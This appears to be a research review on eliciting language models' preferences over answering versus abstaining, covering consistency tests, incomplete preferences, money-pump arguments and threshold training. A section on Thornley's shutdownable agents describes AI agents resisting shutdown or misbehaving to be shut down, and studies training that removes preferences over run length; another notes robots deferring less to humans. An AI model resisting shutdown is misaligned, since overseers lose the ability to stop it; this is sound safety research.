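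The models received a description of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In some questions, they estimated the most this person would pay for one item. In others, they saw two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $300 for flight X and $420 for flight Y, and the prices are $250 and $400. X is $50 below the person's maximum and Y is $20 below, so Y's price would have to fall by $30 to make the person indifferent. If the model instead answers that Y's price would have to rise by $15, that answer implies the person prefers Y, while the earlier estimates imply the person prefers X.

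Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the replies to reduce random variation. They then checked whether any set of values, one for each item, could reproduce the averages. For five of the six models, no such set existed in any of the nine groups of questions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none existed in four of the groups. Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2.1% to 12.5%.

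With enough repetitions, a test like this can detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the errors is more informative. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, which many applications could tolerate, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would be just as inconsistent, or which kind of question comes closer to what a person wants.

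A similar inconsistency would leave the chatbot team with several thresholds. Say a model estimates what the woman asking about ibuprofen would pay to improve each outcome:

| Improvement | Estimated payment |
| --- | --- |
| From a wrong answer to a right one | €20 |
| From a wrong answer to none | €16 |
| From no answer to a right one | €8 |

The last two payments, €16 and €8, should add up to the first, €20, but they come to €24. The first two give an indifference probability of 16/20 = 0.8, the last two give 16/24 ≈ 0.67, and the first and last give (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6. The error penalty is therefore 4, 2 or 1.5, depending on which question the team leaves out.

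A model's ratings of outcomes depend heavily on whether it sees the outcomes separately or together. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 to +50. When each amount had its own prompt, the ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then levelled off. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts.

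The researchers described each curve by an exponent, which is 1 for a straight line. For these two models, the exponent rose from 0.2 or less to between 0.87 and 0.98. A £1 gain is rated 63% as high as a £10 gain at an exponent of 0.2, but only about 10% as high at 0.98. If ratings of "no answer" moved as much, a direct rating would be useless for setting a threshold. When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, their own ratings didn't reliably explain their choices any better than the amounts of money did.

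The measurement method can also change how a model appears to value gambles. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) measured how Gemma 2 9B values gambles over $0, $50 and $100. They asked it for certainty equivalents, and they also had it make a chain of 3,000 choices, each between the gamble it had just picked and a new random one, so that the gambles it favoured turned up most often. The choices gave a finely graded map of its preferences, and the certainty equivalents gave a much coarser one. The researchers had smoothed the choice data, which may account for some of the difference.

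A theory of choice can also fit some models much better than others. Marks and Vollberg found that prospect theory was the best fit for eight of their nine main models, and often a good one, but no theory they tried fitted Llama 4 Maverick well. So it makes sense to follow *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) and use a fitted utility function to describe a model's attitude to risk only if the function predicts the model's behaviour well. Even good predictions don't show how a model chooses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) treats its prospect-theory estimates as a summary of behaviour, not a mechanism.

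### Across wordings and situations

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities they measured change with the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the overall ranking doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

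A high correlation between two lists of utilities is much weaker evidence about any single outcome than about the list as a whole. Suppose that a list of 500 outcomes includes a right answer and a wrong answer whose utilities are two standard deviations apart, and that a rewording moves only "no answer", from 0.6 to 0.9 of the way from wrong to right. The utilities before and after the rewording would still have a correlation above 0.999, even though the error penalty had risen from 1.5 to 9.

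Other work found larger effects of wording and big differences between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gave 30 models choices between sooner and later rewards in eight scenarios, including one about the head of a household. For some models, the rate of choosing the later reward differed by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while for others it barely changed. Abstention rates can change even more, as they did when one line was added to Moon's prompts.

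Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models endorse with the decisions they make in specific cases. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models concrete scenarios and counted how often their choices followed the principle they had favoured. On average, the rate of endorsing a principle and the rate of following it differed by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time but followed it in 53% of scenarios would have a gap of about that size.

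Only part of that gap is inconsistency. In one pair of scenarios, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by swerving into one other person in the first and into two in the second. Someone could accept the first trade and reject the second without contradiction. In another comparison, the general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the scenario is about which of two people the model likes. An opinion about what most people want isn't the model's own preference. The comparisons that vary only an irrelevant detail, such as the gender of a name, are better evidence of unstable preferences.

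A chatbot that outputs "I should abstain on medical questions unless I'm 90% sure" and then answers one at 70% could be inconsistent. But the lower threshold may be right if abstaining would harm this user more than usual. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to keep the harm from abstaining fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's name.

### From preferences to behaviour

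A utility function could be coherent and stable and still have no influence outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by having models write essays, summarize grant proposals, report on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the same model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing which version each came from.

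To check that the quality of the writing could change at all, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt. There were 28 combinations of model and task:

| First version | Second version | Comparisons won by the first | Combinations where the first was clearly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to make an effort | Not urged | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
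| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

(The wins exclude ties.)

The effort instructions show that the models could have done better work, but promising an outcome they preferred didn't improve it. The models do seem to have noticed the sponsor, because quality fell when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, and those entries won 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. That drop could be a trained reaction to harmful subjects, though, so it doesn't show that the models care about winning the funding.

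The result is good evidence against treating these utilities as motives. It is weaker evidence about abstention, because deciding whether to answer is a choice, not a matter of effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Elicited utilities might therefore be better at predicting whether a model answers than how well it writes.

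Mazeika and colleagues also found some agreement between models' fitted utilities and their free choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, which is well above chance when there are many paintings. But a threshold matters most when answering and abstaining have nearly equal value, and the same utilities could be much less reliable there.

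Measuring behaviour directly may work better than relying on preference tests. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compared 15 standard preference tests with behaviour in three games where a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. The tests didn't consistently predict what the language models did in the games, but statistical models fitted to behaviour in one game had some success predicting behaviour in the others. For abstention, this suggests fitting a threshold to a model's decisions on one set of questions and checking it on another, instead of relying on a questionnaire about hypothetical outcomes.

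Coherent choices are not enough to establish a usable value of abstaining. Many large models rank outcomes consistently, but the measured spacing between outcomes varies with the method, and a model can have a consistent ranking without acting on it. A researcher could still find a model whose indifference probability passes every check, but would have to test that probability directly.

### Training on the answers

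A developer who dislikes a model's preferences may train it to give different answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They simulated a citizens' assembly, with a larger model playing six members of the public for each question, and trained Llama on 10,196 preference questions until its choices between "A" and "B" matched the assembly's votes. They tested the trained model on 2,550 new questions and report that the training reduced political bias and generalised to new scenarios.

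The new questions came from the same collection as the training questions and had the same format. Llama's success on them shows that it learned to answer such questions as the assembly would. It could have acquired the assembly's values, or it could have learned a way of answering that has little effect on anything else it does. Because the incentives failed in the writing competition, the second possibility needs to be ruled out.

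If a team measures an indifference probability of 0.6 with standard gambles but wants 0.9, it might train the model on thousands of gambles in which the correct choice follows a threshold of 0.9. When the team repeats the measurement, it gets 0.9, but the model might still answer real questions about ibuprofen at 60% confidence. Before this training, the model's choices in gambles were some guide to how it would answer real questions, because the same earlier training had shaped both. The new training rewarded only the choices in gambles, so it may have broken that connection. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

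Training on gambles could also change behaviour more widely than the team intended, making the model withhold film dates as well as drug advice. Repeating the gambles wouldn't reveal this either. The team needs to keep a measurement method and a set of real questions out of training, and test the model with both before and after.

Developers can also shift measured preferences without retraining the model. Zhu and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's internal activations that matched its preferences among gambles. Adding this direction while the model was running made it take more risks, and subtracting it made it take fewer. These changes also affected how risky the model judged real events to be. This is evidence that the measured preferences correspond to something inside the model. Because an indifference probability applies to a model in a particular configuration, the team should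 measure the system it deploys.

### A test for stability

A researcher who wants to report an indifference probability for a model can check it in six steps:

1. Repeat each question. Ford and colleagues used 15 runs, which gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points when the model answers half the time. Each run should start a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay consistent with them.
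2. Swap the order of "answer" and "abstain", and report the two orders separately before averaging them.
3. Paraphrase the question about ten times without changing the outcomes or their chances. If the paraphrases differ by more than repeated runs of one prompt do, the wording matters.
4. Change the method, for example from a standard gamble to a certainty equivalent. Ford and colleagues' check is useful here: ask for the value of each improvement and see whether the parts add up to the whole.
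5. Check behaviour. Measure the model's confidence on real questions in a phase when it can't abstain, then see which ones it leaves unanswered when it can.
6. Report the spread of results with the central figure, and repeat the whole procedure after any further training.

With seven different chances of being right, 15 runs, two orders and ten paraphrases, the first three steps take 2,100 short replies, which is cheap for most models. The results might look like this for an imaginary model:

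| Condition | Indifference probability | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gamble, "answer" listed first | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| Standard gamble, "abstain" listed first | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| Ten paraphrases | 0.71 to 0.86 | 2.4 to 6.1 |
| Certainty equivalent | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| Decisions on real questions | 0.62 | 1.6 |

Someone who ran only the first gamble many times could report 0.78 with a margin of error of 0.01. That margin would be correct for that prompt but would leave out nearly all the uncertainty about the model. The full set of estimates ranges from 0.62 to 0.86, and the lowest comes from the model's actual decisions.

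The report should also include the cases that produced no number. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without consistent results from their main analysis of how models value future money, and *Mind the Gap* dropped neutral replies to build its rankings. Both choices make sense for studying the preferences that remain. In a test of stability, however, a model's failure to reach an indifference point, or its replying "depends" to most of the gambles, is one of the main results.

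## Indifference, noise and missing preferences

Suppose a prompt gives a model's answer an 80% chance of being right, and the model answers in half its runs and abstains in the other half. An indifference probability of 0.8 is only one of at least three possible explanations for this even split.

The model may be indifferent, valuing answering and abstaining equally and picking arbitrarily. It may instead have a preference that noise hides. For example, a model with an indifference probability of 0.77 prefers to answer at 80%, but a habit of picking the first option on the list ("abstain") could lower its rate of answering from 65% to 50%. Or its preferences may be incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks the two options nor values them equally.

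Indifference and lack of preference sound like the same thing. The difference appears when one of the options gets slightly better.

### The small-improvement test

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) gives an example in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had valued pistachio and mint equally, they would have preferred mint with chips to pistachio. No utilities fit this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, whose utilities must differ.

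The same test works for abstention. The experimenter finds a point where the model answers half the time and then improves one option a little. Raising the chance of being right from 80% to 82% sweetens answering, and adding a pharmacist's phone number to "I don't know" sweetens abstaining. Here is how often three imaginary models would answer, with "abstain" first on the list:

| Chance of being right | Indifferent at 80% | Noisy | No preference |
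| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 12% | 50% |
| 75% | 0% | 27% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The indifferent model switches at the slightest improvement, the noisy model's rate rises steadily, and the model without a preference keeps splitting evenly until the improvement is large. Swapping the order of the options would also reveal the noisy model's bias by raising its rate at 80% to about 77%.

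The experimenter has to check that the model notices the improvement, for example by asking it to choose between an 80% answer and an 82% answer. If it picks at random, it can't tell them apart, and its failure to switch is not evidence about its values. Benavoli and colleagues call this a limit of discernibility and distinguish it from incomparability, which comes from competing values. The test also needs many runs, because a two-point improvement raises the noisy model's rate only from 50% to 60%, and with 100 runs at each level the standard error of that difference is 7 percentage points.

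Even a flat stretch at 50% isn't conclusive evidence of indifference, because the mixture of two thresholds described earlier would also produce one, even though the model would have a definite preference in every run. Asking about two chances of being correct in the same run can help distinguish these cases. A model with one threshold per run would never answer at 75% and abstain at 85%, but a model that picks arbitrarily would do so about a quarter of the time. Such reversals are evidence against a mixture of thresholds, but their absence proves little because a model may be keeping its second reply consistent with its first.

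### An interval instead of a point

The model without a preference always abstains when its chance of being right is low enough and always answers when that chance is high enough. Suppose it always abstains below 0.68 and always answers above 0.92. Those two limits together describe the model's preferences, and the midpoint of 0.8 is no more significant than any other value between them.

An interval like this can arise when someone cares about two things and has no settled way to trade one for the other. Suppose the woman asking about ibuprofen cares about convenience and safety. Getting no answer is worth 0.68 to her if she considers only convenience, and 0.92 if she considers only safety. Answering is better by both standards when confidence is above 92%, and abstaining is better by both when it is below 68%. Between those levels, convenience favors answering and safety favors abstaining.

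Her error penalty, λ, runs from 2.1 to 11.5. The two systems compared earlier were equally good at a λ of 8, so her preferences don't rank them. This interval differs from a margin of error because it would not shrink if the experimenter asked more questions.

### People who would rather flip a coin

Offering people a way not to choose might seem to reveal such gaps directly. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, investigated what people mean when they take it. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, based on the patients' ages, drinking habits and numbers of young dependents. In the first study, 62 people could reply that they would flip a coin, while 60 others had to pick a patient. Their votes on 15 questions were:

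| | For the more popular patient | For the less popular patient | Flip a coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had to pick | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people had to pick a patient, the more popular one got 83% of the votes. When another group could flip a coin instead, that patient got 77% if the coin votes are split evenly and 89% if they are dropped. Splitting them should have reproduced the 83% if people flipped a coin only when the patients seemed about equal. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant, but each person cast 15 votes, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent votes would provide. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin votes would have gone to the more popular patient in a forced choice, so many of the people who flipped a coin must have been leaning one way.

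In one comparison, which is close to a small-improvement test, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to pick overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. People could evidently rank the patients, but flipping a coin had a value of its own. They may have thought it unfair for one drink a week to decide who gets a kidney, or they may not have wanted to be responsible for the decision.

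In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people the coin option and 40 comparisons each, then tested several explanations on the 106 who used it:

| Explanation for flipping a coin | People it fitted best |
| --- | --- |
| The patients are nearly equal | 29 |
| Both patients are strong candidates | 22 |
| The patients are very different | 11 |
| Both patients are weak candidates | 8 |
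| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

(A neural network or a simpler standard model fitted the other 36 people best.)

The explanation in the last row comes closest to incomplete preferences, and it wasn't the best fit for anyone. This is some evidence that conflict between values wasn't the main reason for flipping a coin. However, the researchers tested only one strict version of the explanation and fitted it to 20 answers per person.

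A chatbot team that adds "no preference" to its standard gambles shouldn't assume that the reply means indifference. The team would learn more by offering "they're equally good", "I can't compare them" and "I'd rather not decide" as separate replies. The neutral replies that *Mind the Gap* collected from language models, especially "depends", are ambiguous in the same way.

### Paying to postpone a choice

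Charging people a fee for declining to choose makes that reply easier to interpret. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose a money lottery from a menu or reply "I'm not choosing now". Each person saw 15 menus five times, and one of these 75 decisions, drawn at random, determined their payment. Those who had postponed that decision had to make it at the end, without any new information, and lost 50 pence or 50 cents. An indifferent person has no reason to pay this fee, because she can pick either lottery for free.

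In each round, 15 to 16% of people postponed at least one choice. This share hardly changed with practice, while the share making intransitive choices fell from 25% to 12%. Dohmen and Gerasimou conclude that indifference can't explain the postponements, and suggest incomplete preferences or a dislike of complexity instead.

Two of their menus help separate these explanations. One offered two lotteries with the same average prize, neither clearly safer than the other. The other offered the same lotteries with every chance of a prize cut in half. By the independence axiom, someone who can't rank the first pair shouldn't be able to rank the second. But people postponed the first choice 59 times and the second 192 times, out of 1,540 each. A gap in their preferences would affect both menus equally, so most of the extra postponements probably came from the second menu's awkward probabilities,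 such as 62.5%, or its lower average prizes.

The fee was also so small that a person might have postponed a choice just to save a few seconds of thought. There was a 1 in 75 chance of having to pay it, so postponing cost less than a cent on average.

The same experiment contains evidence of indifference. Many people picked different lotteries when they saw the same menu again, which looks like noise. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether a single ranking with ties could explain all 75 of a person's decisions. It could for 80 people, but for 46 of them only with ties. Indifference doesn't explain every switch, though. When people had chosen differently from the same pair in the first and last rounds, the researchers asked which lottery they now preferred. They named their later choice in 71% of cases and their earlier one in about 25%, and said they didn't know in only 3.5%. "Equally good"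 wasn't an available reply, so some of those who named a lottery may still have been indifferent.

A fee could help interpret a language model's neutral replies in the same way, but only if the model responds to it. Many models barely react to announced penalties, so the experimenter would first have to raise the fee and check whether the model postpones less often.

### What forced choices do to a gap

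If an experiment allows only two replies, a person with incomplete preferences can look like someone with a clear but noisy preference. Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of this for a person who has two utility functions and makes each forced choice by weighing the two against each other, with weights that vary slightly each time.

Suppose the woman gives convenience and safety equal weight on average, and the weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Her threshold then averages 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.024. She would choose the answer half the time at 80% confidence and about four fifths of the time at 82%. Because this small improvement changes her choices so much, the test would suggest an indifference probability of 0.8 with some noise, even though her interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92. The test can reliably find a gap only if she is allowed to say that she can't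 compare the options.

A robot that learns from a person's forced choices may treat her reversals as mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to her, and none if it is certain about her utilities. Benavoli and colleagues show that if she can instead report that two options are incomparable, and the robot keeps her two utility functions separate, no alternative dominates deferring to her as long as she is rational.

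They conclude that the usual way of training AI systems on human preferences, in which people must pick the better of two replies, is "flawed from the start". That seems too strong, because a robot that is uncertain about a person's utilities may still defer to her when her choices look noisy. Allowing incomparable options also has a drawback, because the robot in their model stays undecided and does nothing when none of its options dominates the others.

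### Must a capable agent have complete preferences?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety have argued that gaps like these should disappear as agents become more capable. The argument goes:

1. An agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility is liable to end up with something it considers worse than another outcome it could have had.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid such losses.
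3. So a sufficiently capable agent's preferences will fit expected utility, which requires them to be complete.

The usual argument for the first premise is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose a model has an answer with an 82% chance of being right. It has no preference between abstaining and giving that answer, or between abstaining and giving an answer with an 80% chance. It may then agree to swap the 82% answer for abstaining, and then swap abstaining for the 80% answer. It would end up with a worse answer than the one it could have kept. This can happen even if the model knows about both offers in advance.

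The theorems that defenders of the argument sometimes cite for its first premise don't establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that fit expected utility and does not concern avoidable losses. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern them, but it assumes complete preferences.

The money pump also has a weakness, because the model doesn't have to accept both swaps. A model that preferred silence to the 82% answer, and the 80% answer to silence, would prefer to make each swap, but a model with a gap is only willing to. Thornley points out that such an agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, it could plan never to take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the 82% answer, it would refuse the 80% answer and stay silent, which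 doesn't go against its preferences because it has none between silence and the 80% answer.

In other cases, the plan could conflict with the model's preferences only if every remaining option were worse than something it had given up. A model with transitive preferences and advance information about the offers won't get into that position. If silence unexpectedly becomes unavailable, the model may be stuck with the 80% answer, but that loss results from the unforeseen change rather than the gap in its preferences.

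The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to a designer, who only needs resolute choice to be possible. This is a good reply to a claim about what capable agents will be like. But resolute choice requires memory. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh can't remember what it gave up in the last one, so a user could still make it lose out across conversations.

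The second premise is also open to doubt. Training tends to remove losses that occur during training, and a chatbot's training probably includes few sequences of offers like the one above, so there is no strong reason to expect an interval to shrink to a point as models improve. Showing that present models have such intervals would still take the kind of test described earlier.

### Creating a gap on purpose

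Thornley wants agents to lack certain preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. An agent that prefers to keep running may resist, while one that prefers to stop may misbehave in order to get shut down. Making the agent exactly indifferent is fragile, because any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length. For example, an agent would prefer making more money for its user to making less if it ran for the same time in both cases, but would have no preference between a short life and a long one. Someone with no preference between two ice creams would form one if either got a bad enough topping, but the agent should still have no preference between lives of different lengths, however much one of them is improved.

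Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents. Each agent moved round a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the run last longer. The agent earned less for a run length that it had already chosen often in the same series of runs, and it couldn't tell which lengths those were. The reward for a coin was

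*d*^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *d* is a number between 0 and 1, *N* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *c* is the coin's value and *m* is the most that an agent could collect in a run of this length. Suppose *d* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. Because the agent can't tell what it chose before, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

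Dividing by *m* should keep the choice random when one option improves. If the best coin in a long run is worth 3 and the best in a short run is worth 2, each gives the same reward before the multiplier, and this would still be true if the 3 were raised to 30.

The researchers measured randomness by entropy, which is 1 bit when the agent chooses two lengths equally often, 0.47 bits when it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The trained agents learned to vary their run lengths and to collect coins effectively, and they needed few extra runs compared with agents trained in the ordinary way. But the agents were very simple, so this is only early evidence that the method could work on a language model.

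An agent trained to choose at random might also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under further plausible conditions, it won't resist. They say that real actions only change the agent's chances of running for various lengths of time, and that under those conditions it will never give anything up to shift those chances. The grid experiment didn't test the conditions.

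The behavioural definition suits this project because the designer cares only about what the agent does. It is less suited to measuring how an existing model values abstaining. By this definition, the noisy model in the earlier table has no preference anywhere from 65% to 95%, although it has an indifference probability of 0.77. Entropy can't distinguish the three explanations of an even split either, because they all give 1 bit at 80%.

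### When no odds are good enough

Someone who ranks every pair of options can still lack an indifference probability. Suppose a wrong answer could kill the woman, and she thinks no chance of a right answer short of certainty justifies the risk. Her preferences then violate continuity, and she has no indifference probability below 1.

A standard gamble can't establish this. If she still prefers silence at 99.99%, her indifference probability could be above 1 or 0.99999, the figure that chaining gave for a fatal error. The experimenter can report only that it is above 0.9999, which puts λ above 9,999.

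Representing an absolute priority requires a list of utility numbers instead of a single one. With a lexicographic utility, the agent compares options by the first number and looks at the second only if the first is tied, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. For a chatbot, the first number could be the chance of avoiding a death and the second the usefulness of the reply. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the second good can make up for any loss of the first.

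The standard objection is that an agent like this may never act, since almost everything carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that refuses to drive out for coffee because it might kill someone on the way. Silence also carries risk. If an answer carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, but the woman's own guess would carry a two-in-a-million chance, the chatbot has to answer. If the figures were reversed, it would have to stay silent. Usefulness would matter only when the two risks were exactly equal, which almost never happens.

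Ignoring risks below one in a million would let the chatbot act. But a million answers just under that limit could still cause about one death. Someone would also have to choose the limit, and so decide what odds are acceptable, which an absolute rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

The absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose for shutdown instructions largely avoids this problem, because it depends on obeying a clear instruction rather than on uncertain outcomes. In their model, every action either complies with the instruction or doesn't, so all complying actions tie on the first number, and the robot can choose the most useful of them. They add that stopping has to be safe, as when a qualified pilot can take over from an autopilot. The solution works less well if actions only change the probability of compliance, because exact ties then become rare again.

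The same distinction applies to refusals. A chatbot can't guarantee that what it writes will never harm anyone, so an absolute rule against contributing to a death would leave it comparing tiny risks. It has much more control over its own words. A rule never to write instructions for making a nerve agent leaves nearly every other reply available, and the chatbot can choose among them by weighing benefits against harms.

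## Choosing a threshold without a stable measurement

Testing may give a developer only an interval for the model's indifference probability, or no usable number, but the ibuprofen chatbot still has to answer or abstain. Its developer can instead get the threshold from people, for example by using the team's median of 0.80, and apply it outside the model.

### An external threshold

An external threshold is a rule outside the model that releases an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds *t*. The model supplies the answer and some evidence of how likely it is to be right, but the decision to release the answer no longer depends on how the model weighs errors. In RiskEval, a rule of this kind raised utility for every model.

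Moon built such a rule for the 12 small model versions that had barely responded to stated thresholds:

1. The prompt told the model never to abstain, so it tried every question.
2. A new chat showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. Moon recorded the probability that the model gave to "True".
3. Moon used other questions, with known answers, to work out how often an answer with a given score was right.
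4. The rule released the answer if this corrected probability was above *t*.

The table compares this rule with the prompt that included the "I abstain" line, on the same 500 questions. Scores are in points per question on the penalty scale, where never answering earns 0.

| *t* | Answered, external threshold | Right when answered | Score | Answered, "I abstain" line | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
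| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 0.18 | 7% | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 0.05 | 9% | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 0.01 | 8% | −0.05 |

(Each figure is an average over the 12 versions, so the columns don't combine exactly.)

Coverage falls as *t* rises, because the rule can't release an answer at 0.9 that it withholds at 0.75. The external threshold did better for all 12 versions at 0.5, but its average lead at 0.75 is small enough to be due to chance. A perfect rule that released only the right answers would score about 0.47 at every threshold, so the external threshold achieved almost none of the possible gain at 0.9.

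These figures are also a best case, because the questions used for the correction came from the same collections as the test questions. When Moon made the correction with TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, the rule answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than never answering. When the correction was made with PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, though it still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. Presumably an answer with a given score is less likely to be right when the question is about an obscure fact.

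A better judge of answers doesn't remove this problem. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 of the model's own answers to predict which were right. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the trained judge raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the share of released answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it scored slightly worse than never answering would. At a threshold of 0.65, an error rate above 35% loses points, and 46% of the answers it released on NQ-Open were wrong.

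Some of those errors may have been right answers, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches. A reviewer who checked 150 replies found 40 that the grader had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting those grades brought the NQ-Open score close to zero but didn't make it clearly positive.

Terven and colleagues also calibrated their judge only on TriviaQA. A chatbot team should therefore calibrate on drug questions its users ask, and recalibrate when those questions change. It may not need many labelled questions. For the released version of OLMo 3, Moon got a negative score at 0.75 with 100 and a positive one with 200.

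### Training a model to respond to the stakes

An external threshold requires an extra query for every answer, so a developer might prefer a model that follows a threshold stated in its prompt.

Moon tried to train OLMo 3 to do this, using 2,276 quiz questions with the rule stated at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target reply was an answer if the corrected probability was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Afterwards the model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. Moon also tested two thresholds that the model hadn't seen in training. At 0.3 it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold calls for more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

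Training on four thresholds instead of two put the answering rates in the right order (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75), but adding the same short line still brought the rate back to 93%. Qwen2.5-7B learned better from two thresholds than the other model did, scoring 0.09 points per question at 0.75, a threshold it hadn't seen in training. Moon trained Qwen2.5-7B only once, so the difference between the two models could be partly luck.

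Another approach is to train one model for each penalty, so that no model has to interpret the stakes. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained models this way in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The reward was the usual score with an error penalty. On logic puzzles, a model trained with no penalty got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut this to below 2%, mostly because the models abstained on hard puzzles. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%.

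Training a separate model for each penalty suits a developer who wants to offer users two or three levels of caution, but it doesn't give a continuous choice. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on all five penalties, stating the current penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained only on the average penalty did slightly better than the one trained on all five.

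Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had also tried to train a single model to work at every threshold, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute this to a step in the training method, which samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

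Suppose two of four replies are abstentions and two are wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1. Their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalized rewards are +1 for the abstentions and −1 for the errors. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which gives the same normalized rewards. The size of the penalty can make a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

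He and colleagues removed the division. They also multiplied all three payoffs by (1 − *t*)^*b* to stop the largest penalties from dominating, and raised *b* from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling doesn't change the best decision. Their smaller model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%.

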